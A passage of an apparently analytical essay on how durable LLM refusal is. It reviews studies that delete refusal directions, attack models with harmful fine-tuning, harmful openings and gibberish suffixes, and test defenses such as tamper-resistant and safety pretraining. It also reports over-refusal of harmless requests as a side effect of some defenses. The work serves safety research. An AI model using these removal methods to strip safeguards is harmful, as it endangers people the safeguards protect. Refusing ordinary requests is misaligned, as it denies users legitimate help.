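After retraining, deletion did more damage to the models' other abilities. Two of the three retrained models lost about five points on MMLU, and about 11 percent of the retrained Llama's answers stopped making sense. Some of those answers may have counted as refusals, but too few to explain the result. In Wimsatt's terms, refusal had become more entrenched, because removing it now disrupted other abilities, but that doesn't mean that anything restores it.

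Xie and colleagues tried to train models to restore refusal. While fine-tuning a model to refuse, they repeatedly deleted its refusal direction at random layers and tokens, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. Afterwards, deletion produced harmful answers to 0.2 percent of harmful requests in Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5 percent, and to none in Gemma 7B, down from 78.9 percent. The retrained Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when the researchers deleted the direction they had found in the original model, but it gave harmful answers to 36.9 percent of requests when they found a new direction in the retrained model and deleted that. Refusal in Llama 2 had partly moved to another direction that a tester could also find.

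Xie and colleagues call this rebuilding refusal. The model could equally have learned to refuse by several routes at once, so that losing one matters less and nothing has to be rebuilt. They tested only whether the answers were harmful, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also trained Llama 3 8B with only the random deletion, and separately with only the examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals.

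| Harmful answers from Llama 3 8B, in percent | After deletion | After a harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| With harmful openings only | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| With random deletion only | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| With both | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each part protected the model almost entirely against one disturbance and hardly at all against the other. At least in this model, then, returning to refusal in the middle of an answer and still refusing after the loss of a direction seem to depend on different things. A developer who trains one ability cannot assume that the model will also gain the other.

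The training made the model moderately worse in other ways. Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4, and its score on a test of conversation fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. The more often the researchers deleted the direction during training, the more harmless requests the model refused, from 20.0 percent with no deletion to 49.5 percent with constant deletion. They chose a rate in between, at which the model refused 28.5 percent.

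Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, take a quite different approach, which is to make the refusal direction hard to find. Their measure of how well a direction separates two sets of requests is

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ measure how widely each set spreads around its average. With averages of 8 and 5 and spreads of 1 and 1, *d* is 4.5. If training moves the averages to 6.2 and 5.8, *d* falls to 0.08, and the difference between them is no longer much of a guide to refusal. Brugere and colleagues reduce *d* while training the model to keep refusing, so that something other than this direction has to carry the refusal.

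They compared their method with six earlier defenses on eight models, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines resistance to harm with the quality of ordinary answers. Their method averaged 0.80, against 0.47 for models with no defense, and every earlier defense scored lower than no defense on at least one model. Some earlier defenses had seemed safe only because they had damaged the model. One almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but the model then also refused 86 percent of harmless test requests. The comparison did not include longer refusals or Xie and colleagues' method.

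Brugere and colleagues' test was also limited because the requests used to search for the direction largely overlapped with those in their training data, and no attack optimized a new direction against the finished model. Even if their defense holds up, it works more by hiding the direction from attackers than by helping the model recover refusal after the direction is removed.

### Refusals that survive further training

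Neither Xie and colleagues nor Brugere and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect against it. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps (each step is one update of the weights). By comparison, six steps had been enough to remove most of Llama 2's refusal.

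Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found such results much less reliable than they seemed. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), they repeated the tests of TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, with small changes. Changing the attack's random choices, the training software or the prompt format could overturn the original conclusion. A defense that depends on such details probably withstands only one version of an attack.

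The number of steps is another weak point, because the attacker chooses it. *A Few Steps Further* argues that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and reports that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode when the same attack continues. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that developers of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred. That is still far more than ordinary refusal training withstands.

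Most companies that publish the weights of leading models don't report testing them against harmful fine-tuning before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one model whose developer reported doing so, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims of durability to precisely defined threats. This advice fits Slater's rule that only relevant disturbances count. "This model's refusal is durable" is incomplete unless it specifies the threat, just as "this watch is waterproof" is incomplete without a depth.

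### The cost of spreading refusal out

If refusal depends on many parts of a network, it is hard for an attacker to remove but also hard for a developer to adjust. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a training method that avoids this problem. They used three methods to train pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse. In the first, the model imitated good answers. In the second, it also imitated written reasoning about whether each request was harmful. The third was preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to each request.

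They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few components, that developers could strengthen without harming other abilities, and that small, targeted edits could correct. No method achieved all three. In Gemma, preference training spread refusal fairly evenly across components and reduced the success rate of one set of attacks to zero, compared with 31.0 percent for imitation and 7.9 percent for imitation with reasoning. But the model also refused 31.6 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and steering a single attention head did not correct this. The version trained by imitation with reasoning refused only 0.8 percent of such requests, but it had to write out its reasoning each time, which takes more compute.

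The effects also varied between models. In Llama, adding a direction to strengthen refusal destroyed other abilities. The imitation-trained version's score on a small set of exam questions fell from 35.5 percent to zero as the strength increased. Gemma's scores barely changed under similar treatment. So whether refusal can be separated from other abilities seems to depend on the model as well as on the training.

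The trilemma that Nguyen and colleagues describe is a pattern in nine trained models, not a proof that the three aims conflict. Preference training used different examples from the other two methods, so some of the differences may come from the data. Nguyen and colleagues also did not delete the refusal direction from these models, so the experiment shows how the methods distribute refusal but not how well refusal survives that deletion.

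Their worry about correction still applies to any mechanism that restores refusal. A model that reliably went back to refusing after interference would also do so when its developer tried to stop it from refusing nurses' questions about overdoses. Doctors face a similar problem with the immune system, which heals wounds but also attacks transplanted kidneys.

### Would a trained mechanism satisfy Boyd?

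Boyd's account allows for engineered mechanisms, just as a pacemaker can keep a heartbeat regular even though an engineer designed it. The account also allows for more than one mechanism, so one form of training could protect refusal against deletion and another could protect it against harmful openings.

What the mechanism maintains matters more. Most of these experiments measured only whether the model declined or its answers were harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass many of them without recognizing harm. To show that training maintains the whole refusal cluster, researchers would also have to test the cluster's other properties after a disturbance.

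Longer refusals, random deletion and tamper-resistant training all seem to make refusal more resistant to disturbance. On the weaker reading of Boyd, a common cause is enough, so ordinary refusal may already qualify as a stable kind without them. On a stricter reading, which requires resistance or repair, refusal in Xie and colleagues' version of Llama 3 plausibly qualifies with respect to deletion. But if a missing property has to reappear, as in Serpico and Guala's description of homeostasis, none of these models has met the standard. Nobody in these experiments removed refusal from a specially trained model, trained the model on something unrelated, and found that refusal had returned.

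The stricter reading has the awkward consequence that refusal could be a kind in the retrained Llama 3 8B but not in the original. Xie and colleagues retrained the model on about 6,500 examples, which took 45 minutes on one processor. In ordinary use, the original gave harmful answers to 2.4 percent of their harmful requests and the retrained model to none, so a user would hardly notice the difference. Putting the two models in separate categories might suit someone who studies edited models, but someone who studies ordinary users would have little reason to do so.

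## Whether age, amount of training or connections explain the ease of removal

Xie and colleagues took 45 minutes to make one model's refusal resist deletion after the model's normal training had ended. Learning refusal late therefore does not by itself make it easy to delete. Ordinary refusal may still be easy to delete because it is too recent, too lightly trained, or too poorly connected to the rest of what the model has learned, such as why a particular request would hurt somebody. Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying ordinary models, because their refusal is learned late, lightly trained and probably poorly connected. They have to train models that differ in only one of these respects, which is difficult.

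### Starting safety training earlier

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. Three models received safety data starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens and continuing until the end. Before the safety data was introduced, a model saw only text that a filter had classed as safe. A fourth model saw only this filtered text throughout.

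The safety data came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to explain the dangers and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses and explains why. For some of the models, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text, so the model learned to predict the tag near dangerous material. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to a tag.

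All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, and were finally fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics data. At each stage, Sam and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest rate.

| Stage | Safest start, ordinary text generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
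|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After post-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20 percent | 0 percent |

After pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe with ordinary generation. Timing made the clearest difference after the mathematics stage, which most resembles a removal experiment.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The model that started at 0 percent trained on the safety mix for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60 percent trained on it for 240 billion. If the mix stayed the same, the first model trained on two and a half times as much safety data. Its advantage with SafeBeam could therefore come from the earlier start, the larger amount of data or both. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this.

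Neither age nor amount of training can explain why a start at 20 percent beat a start at 0 percent with ordinary generation, since the training that began at 0 percent was both older and more extensive. A model may make better use of warnings once it has learned something about the world. The difference could also be due to chance, because the error ranges reflect only repeated sampling of answers from a finished model, and two pretraining runs with identical data might differ too.

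The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of learning to refuse early, because every model that began on safety data continued with it until the end of pretraining. Post-training then taught every model more refusal, and the training on mathematics may have removed mostly what was learned at that later stage.

Sam and colleagues did not delete a refusal direction or fine-tune the models on harmful examples, but they did add gibberish to harmful requests. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted this attack much better than the one that started at 0 percent, which reverses the order in the table. So an early start seems to help against some disturbances but not others.

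Starting earlier also affected how the models represented harm. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell safe web text from unsafe text using a model's activations, and it did slightly better on models that had started earlier. The advantage was larger with the warning tags. But models can often still recognize harm after they stop refusing, so improving this ability may do little to protect refusal.

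### More data, or different data

The safety data in that experiment came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this data from the first token onward and compared it with an ordinarily pretrained model. Before any post-training, the ordinary model gave harmful completions to 44 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model to 11 percent. After post-training, both rates were close to zero, but the difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics.

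| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, in percent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4 |

In the second row, a model that had seen very little harmful material in training was worse at refusing it than one trained on the ordinary web. This is evidence against the view that filtering the training data is enough. Maini and colleagues think the model had never learned how to respond to such material. If so, durable refusal depends partly on knowledge of harm, and that would be a connection of the sort that ordinary refusal may lack.

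Each later row adds a new type of safety data but also increases the total amount, so the rows can't show whether type or quantity matters. Timing and quantity are also mixed together in the comparison of warning tags. The rate after the mathematics was about 8 percent when the researchers used the tags during pretraining, and about 30 percent when they used them only in fine-tuning. But pretraining is far longer than fine-tuning, so the first model had also seen far more tagged text.

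These models are small, and training on mathematics seems to damage their refusal more than it damaged that of the larger Llama 2 7B. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, that model's rate of harmful answers rose only to 3.3 percent. Earlier safety training might make less difference in a model whose refusal already survives training on mathematics.

### Harmful fine-tuning as a test

Refusal that survives further training on school mathematics might still fail when someone deliberately tries to remove it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this with a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divided each pretraining document into segments of around 100 words and followed each segment with a short verdict on whether it was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it involved. They ended the text after an unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop there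 too. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in this form and used the same verdicts in post-training.

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, this model gave harmful answers to 7 percent of harmful requests. The rate was above 75 percent for both an ordinary model of the same size and Maini and colleagues' finished model, and still above 60 percent when their model used SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues had included large quantities of safety data from the start of pretraining, but harmful fine-tuning still removed most of its effect, so age and amount together were not enough to make the training hard to remove.

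The 7 percent rate depends on two precautions that only a company running the model for its customers can take. The company adds a few of its own safety examples to the customer's data and begins each answer in a way that prompts a verdict. Without these precautions, the rate was 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning and rose from zero to 20.75 percent after harmless fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out both precautions, so the method offers little protection against deliberate removal in open models.

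Li and colleagues also trained a model on the verdicts only in post-training. With the precautions in place, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased this model's habit of giving verdicts, while the habit lasted longer in the model that was also trained to give them in pretraining. This suggests that early or heavy training makes the habit last longer than late and light training does, but again the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

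In a more informative comparison, the researchers trained models with verdicts in one stage, both stages or neither, and then attacked them without changing their weights.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Harmful answers after a harmful opening, in percent | Harmful answers with added gibberish, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 | 35.7 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 | 60.2 |
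| No | Yes | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 | 1.6 |

The model in the second row was trained to give verdicts throughout pretraining. This seemed to work before post-training, when such a model completed 2.9 percent of harmful prompts harmfully, compared with 9.9 percent for a model without that training. After post-training without verdicts, it was no safer than a model that had never seen one. The habit was as old and as well trained as anything else the model had learned, yet it stopped protecting the model without anyone trying to remove it.

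Li and colleagues attribute this result to the difference between pretraining text and the conversations used in post-training. On this explanation, the model had learned to judge web pages but not to apply that habit when answering a user. The habit may have been dormant, since the same pretraining more than halved the rate of harmful answers when post-training also used verdicts. Either way, early and extensive practice helped only when later training made use of it.

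One of their smaller experiments comes closer to varying only the amount of training. They trained models with 360 million weights, placing a verdict at least once every 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words. After a harmful opening, the models gave harmful answers 21.2, 27.0, 39.4 and 33.0 percent of the time, respectively. More frequent verdicts generally lowered the rate, though it was higher at 300 words than at 1,000. But frequent verdicts also interrupt a harmful answer sooner, so the improvement may have little to do with how thoroughly the model had learned to give them.

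Nor does a late start always make a behavior fragile, since some behaviors that researchers deliberately added after pretraining have survived later safety training.

### Knowledge that a model never acquired

The most durable safeguard in this literature comes from changing pretraining, which might suggest that age explains how hard a safeguard is to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 10 percent of documents. The resulting models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

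But the filter left the models without the knowledge rather than making them refuse, and O'Brien and colleagues did not even train them to act as assistants. Removing knowledge protects against attackers better than training refusal does, but it is not evidence about how refusal works. Someone who removes refusal only has to stop the model from withholding what it already knows, while someone who attacks a filtered model has to teach it a new subject.

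O'Brien and colleagues examined this difference with two small models from Maini and colleagues' project, one of which had been pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably more likely than the other to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training text, but not for propensities such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Complying takes no special knowledge, so removing any particular set of documents would not prevent it.

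Even knowledge can be hard to keep out of a model if the model can infer it from other things it has learned. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. Their model learned what each drug did, including the harmful effects, and learned to name a drug when given a harmless effect. The researchers removed all text that named a drug as a way of causing a harmful effect. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2 percent of requests for a drug that would cause a harmful effect. It had evidently combined its knowledge of harmful effects with what it had learned about working backward from an effect to a drug.

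Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly stopped this, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. So connections can undermine refusal. The ability that refusal suppresses may draw on much of what the model knows, while refusal itself depends on very little, and the ability remains once refusal weakens.

### Whether pretrained categories resist the same edits

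The argument from easy removal needs a control. The fragility of refusal shows that it differs from well-established categories only if those categories would survive the same treatment, and the argument includes no evidence that they would. Similarly, a chemist who dissolves a ring in acid can conclude that it is not gold only if the same acid does not dissolve gold.

Truth is a good comparison because a model has to deal with true and false statements throughout pretraining. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with post-trained versions. They computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements the way Arditi and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from requests. The direction was very similar before and after post-training. On the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version,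 a classifier built on the base model's direction sorted 95.9 percent of statements about cities correctly. A classifier built on the Instruct model's own direction sorted 94.7 percent correctly.

The refusal direction had changed much more. When Du and colleagues added the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused every harmless request they tried, but it refused only 8 percent when they added the base model's direction instead. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction in OLMo had only a weak precursor. By these measures, truth is an older category than refusal, which is mostly new.

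Yet the older category was also easy to push around. Du and colleagues asked the models to label statements as true or false, then added or subtracted the truthfulness direction to reverse the answers. Let *d* be the average probability of answering "true" minus that of answering "false", measured on false statements, and let *d′* be the same quantity after the edit. The size of the effect is

*E* = (*d′* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

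If *d* starts at −0.8 and the edit raises it to 0.64, then *E* = 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8, or 80 percent of the largest possible change. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 on six sets of statements. A single direction therefore strongly influences how the model labels statements, even though it formed in pretraining and post-training barely changed it.

Pushing a model to call false statements true is a control for adding a direction, not for deleting one. Like pushing a model to refuse questions about yoga, it doesn't show that the model can no longer distinguish true from false. The self-repair experiments are slightly closer to a control for deletion, but their results are mixed. Changing one or two neurons seriously damaged a model's true-or-false judgments, but GPT-2 could still supply the right name after losing three attention heads.

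Concept erasure is a more direct counterpart to deletion. It edits a model's activations so that no linear classifier can find a chosen concept in them, and researchers have applied it to concepts as basic as parts of speech. A model learns about nouns and verbs early and uses them in almost every sentence, yet simple arithmetic can remove their linear trace. That is no reason to doubt that nouns are a real category of English. The model may still be able to use the concept after erasure, since it may also store it in a nonlinear form. The same is true of refusal, which is one reason to test behavior as well as activations after a deletion.

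*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an even smaller edit, setting one particular weight out of billions to zero, can destroy a model's ability to produce sensible text. That ability is the oldest and most thoroughly trained one a language model has, and nearly all its other abilities depend on it. So if a tiny, well-chosen change can remove something, that does not show that it is recent, lightly trained or isolated.

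Zeroing that weight damages nearly everything the model does, so removing refusal is still unusual in how little else it damages. This is evidence that refusal has low entrenchment, in Wimsatt's sense, but much weaker evidence about whether the properties of refusal belong together.

Du and colleagues' deletion results also complicate the idea that light training makes refusal fragile.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Refused before deletion, in percent | Refused after deletion, in percent |
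|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21 | 17 |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations only | 99 | 79 |
| Instruct, with full post-training | 98 | 1 |

The model with full post-training lost nearly all of its refusal, while the model that had only learned from examples kept most of it. The reverse would be expected if more training made refusal harder to delete. The later stages of post-training may concentrate refusal along one direction, which would explain the result. But different organizations post-trained these two models on different data, and the scores count only stock phrases at the start of 100 answers, so the contrast may not be due to the amount of training. The result still shows that deletion can fail on refusal that a model learned late and from examples alone.

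Fine-tuning experiments need their own control. O'Brien and colleagues suppressed knowledge that a model had already acquired by using circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. When they then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the knowledge quickly came back. Models that had never acquired the knowledge learned nothing about it from the same text.

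Pretrained knowledge returned after harmless training, and nobody has shown that refusal does the same. But the suppression of that knowledge was also added late in training, and it wore off much as refusal does. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who compared fine-tuning to a wrapper around abilities that the model keeps. If late training is easy to undo whatever it is meant to hide, the weakness belongs to late training in general, as Ji and colleagues' experiment with film reviews also suggested.

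A fair comparison would remove refusal and knowledge in the same way and then check whether each recovers. It would also start with a category that the model learned in pretraining and that has as little to do with the rest of its knowledge as refusal seems to. Models learn truth and grammar earlier than refusal, get more training on them, and connect them to more of their other knowledge, so any of these three differences could explain why truth and grammar behave differently from refusal. But when they are just as easy to edit as refusal, none of the three can have protected them.

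### Teaching reasons

Connections are harder to define than age or amount of training. One way to create them is to teach a model why it should refuse, so that refusal depends on things it knows about people and consequences. The moral education data in *Safety Pretraining* was an attempt at this. A language model rewrote conversations that ended in refusals as articles about the ethics involved. After training on mathematics, the rate of harmful answers was 25.1 percent without the articles and 20.0 percent with them. Maini and colleagues took this reduction as a sign that the model was beginning to internalize principles. But the articles also repeated the lessons of the refusals in another format, and the repetition may have helped as much as the reasons.

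The same difficulty arises with the longer refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues added late in training. These refusals included ethical reasons, and models trained on them kept refusing after the refusal direction was deleted. If the reasons were responsible, connections can matter more than age or amount of training. But the refusals also differed from ordinary ones in length and variety, and either difference might have spread refusal over more directions.

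Li and colleagues tried to create connections more literally. In one version of their method, each verdict came with a short hint about how one passage of text led to the next. The hints made the model more resistant to attacks that don't change its weights, but it still lost its protection when someone fine-tuned it without the company's precautions. The hints only linked neighboring passages, which is very different from understanding why fraud is wrong.

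Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that training carries over better to new situations when it includes reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas almost disappeared. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts.

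Both are about how widely good behavior spreads, and neither tests how hard it is to remove. A model could refuse in every language and setting because one mechanism handles them all, and then stop refusing in all of them when someone disables that mechanism. Teaching reasons might even make this more likely, if it replaces many separate habits with one general habit.

### An experiment that would separate the three

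To separate the effects of age, amount of training and connections, a researcher would need to vary each while holding the other two fixed. Two settings for each would require eight models. The researcher could teach refusal near the beginning or end of pretraining, with 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and with reasons that fit or don't fit.

For the last pair, half of the models would be trained on refusals with their proper explanations, for example that forging a prescription could poison someone. The other half would be trained on the same refusals with the explanations shuffled among the requests, so that a refusal to forge a prescription might come with a warning about picking pockets. Both halves would be trained on the same words the same number of times, but only the first could learn how the reasons relate to the requests. This would remove the main weakness of the moral education result,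 in which adding reasons also added training data.

To allow for forgetting in the early models, the researcher could add others that learn to refuse late and then continue pretraining for as long afterwards as the early ones did. If these models lose refusal as easily as the early ones, how early a model learned to refuse matters less than how much pretraining followed. She would also write the refusals as conversations with a user, since Li and colleagues' verdicts on web pages had no effect on a model whose post-training left out refusals. And she would keep refusals out of post-training, so that the models didn't all receive the same late training in refusal.

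As in the two-model test of timing, she would start from models that refuse about equally often and count the harmful examples, *N*, that it takes to make each one answer half of a set of harmful requests. A simple way to describe the results is

log₁₀ *N* = *b* + *eE* + *aA* + *cC*,

where *E* is 1 for early training and 0 for late, *A* is 1 for the larger amount, and *C* is 1 for reasons that fit. The other letters are the effects to be estimated. Suppose that *b* = 1, *e* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. Then a model with none of the advantages loses refusal after 10 examples. An early start alone raises this to about 16, more data alone to about 32, and fitting reasons alone to 100. With all three, it takes about 500. These numbers are invented, but a result like this would mean that connections mattered most.

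The effects may depend on one another. Reasons might help only when a model is trained on enough of them to learn the pattern, in which case *C* would make a difference with 100,000 examples but not with 10,000. The researcher therefore needs all eight combinations and can't change only one factor at a time from a single starting point.

She would also search for the refusal direction separately in each model and delete it. After each kind of removal, she would measure the whole refusal cluster and some unrelated abilities. If refusal with fitting reasons were hard to remove but removing it did no other damage, something other than entrenchment would have to explain why it was so durable.

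Nobody in these studies has done this, in large part because it takes so much computing time. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs used 32 processors for six or seven days, so eight runs would take the same machines around seven weeks, without any repeats to rule out chance. Smaller models would take less computing, and Li and colleagues found that their method's advantage against attacks on the prompt or the opening held in models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. An experiment could reasonably start at the bottom of that range.

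As a control, the researcher should teach each model a harmless habit, such as ending answers with a rhyme, in the same eight combinations. If refusal were easy to remove in all of them, while the habit became hard to remove with age, more training or more connections, that would provide the evidence needed to argue that refusal lacks a maintaining mechanism.
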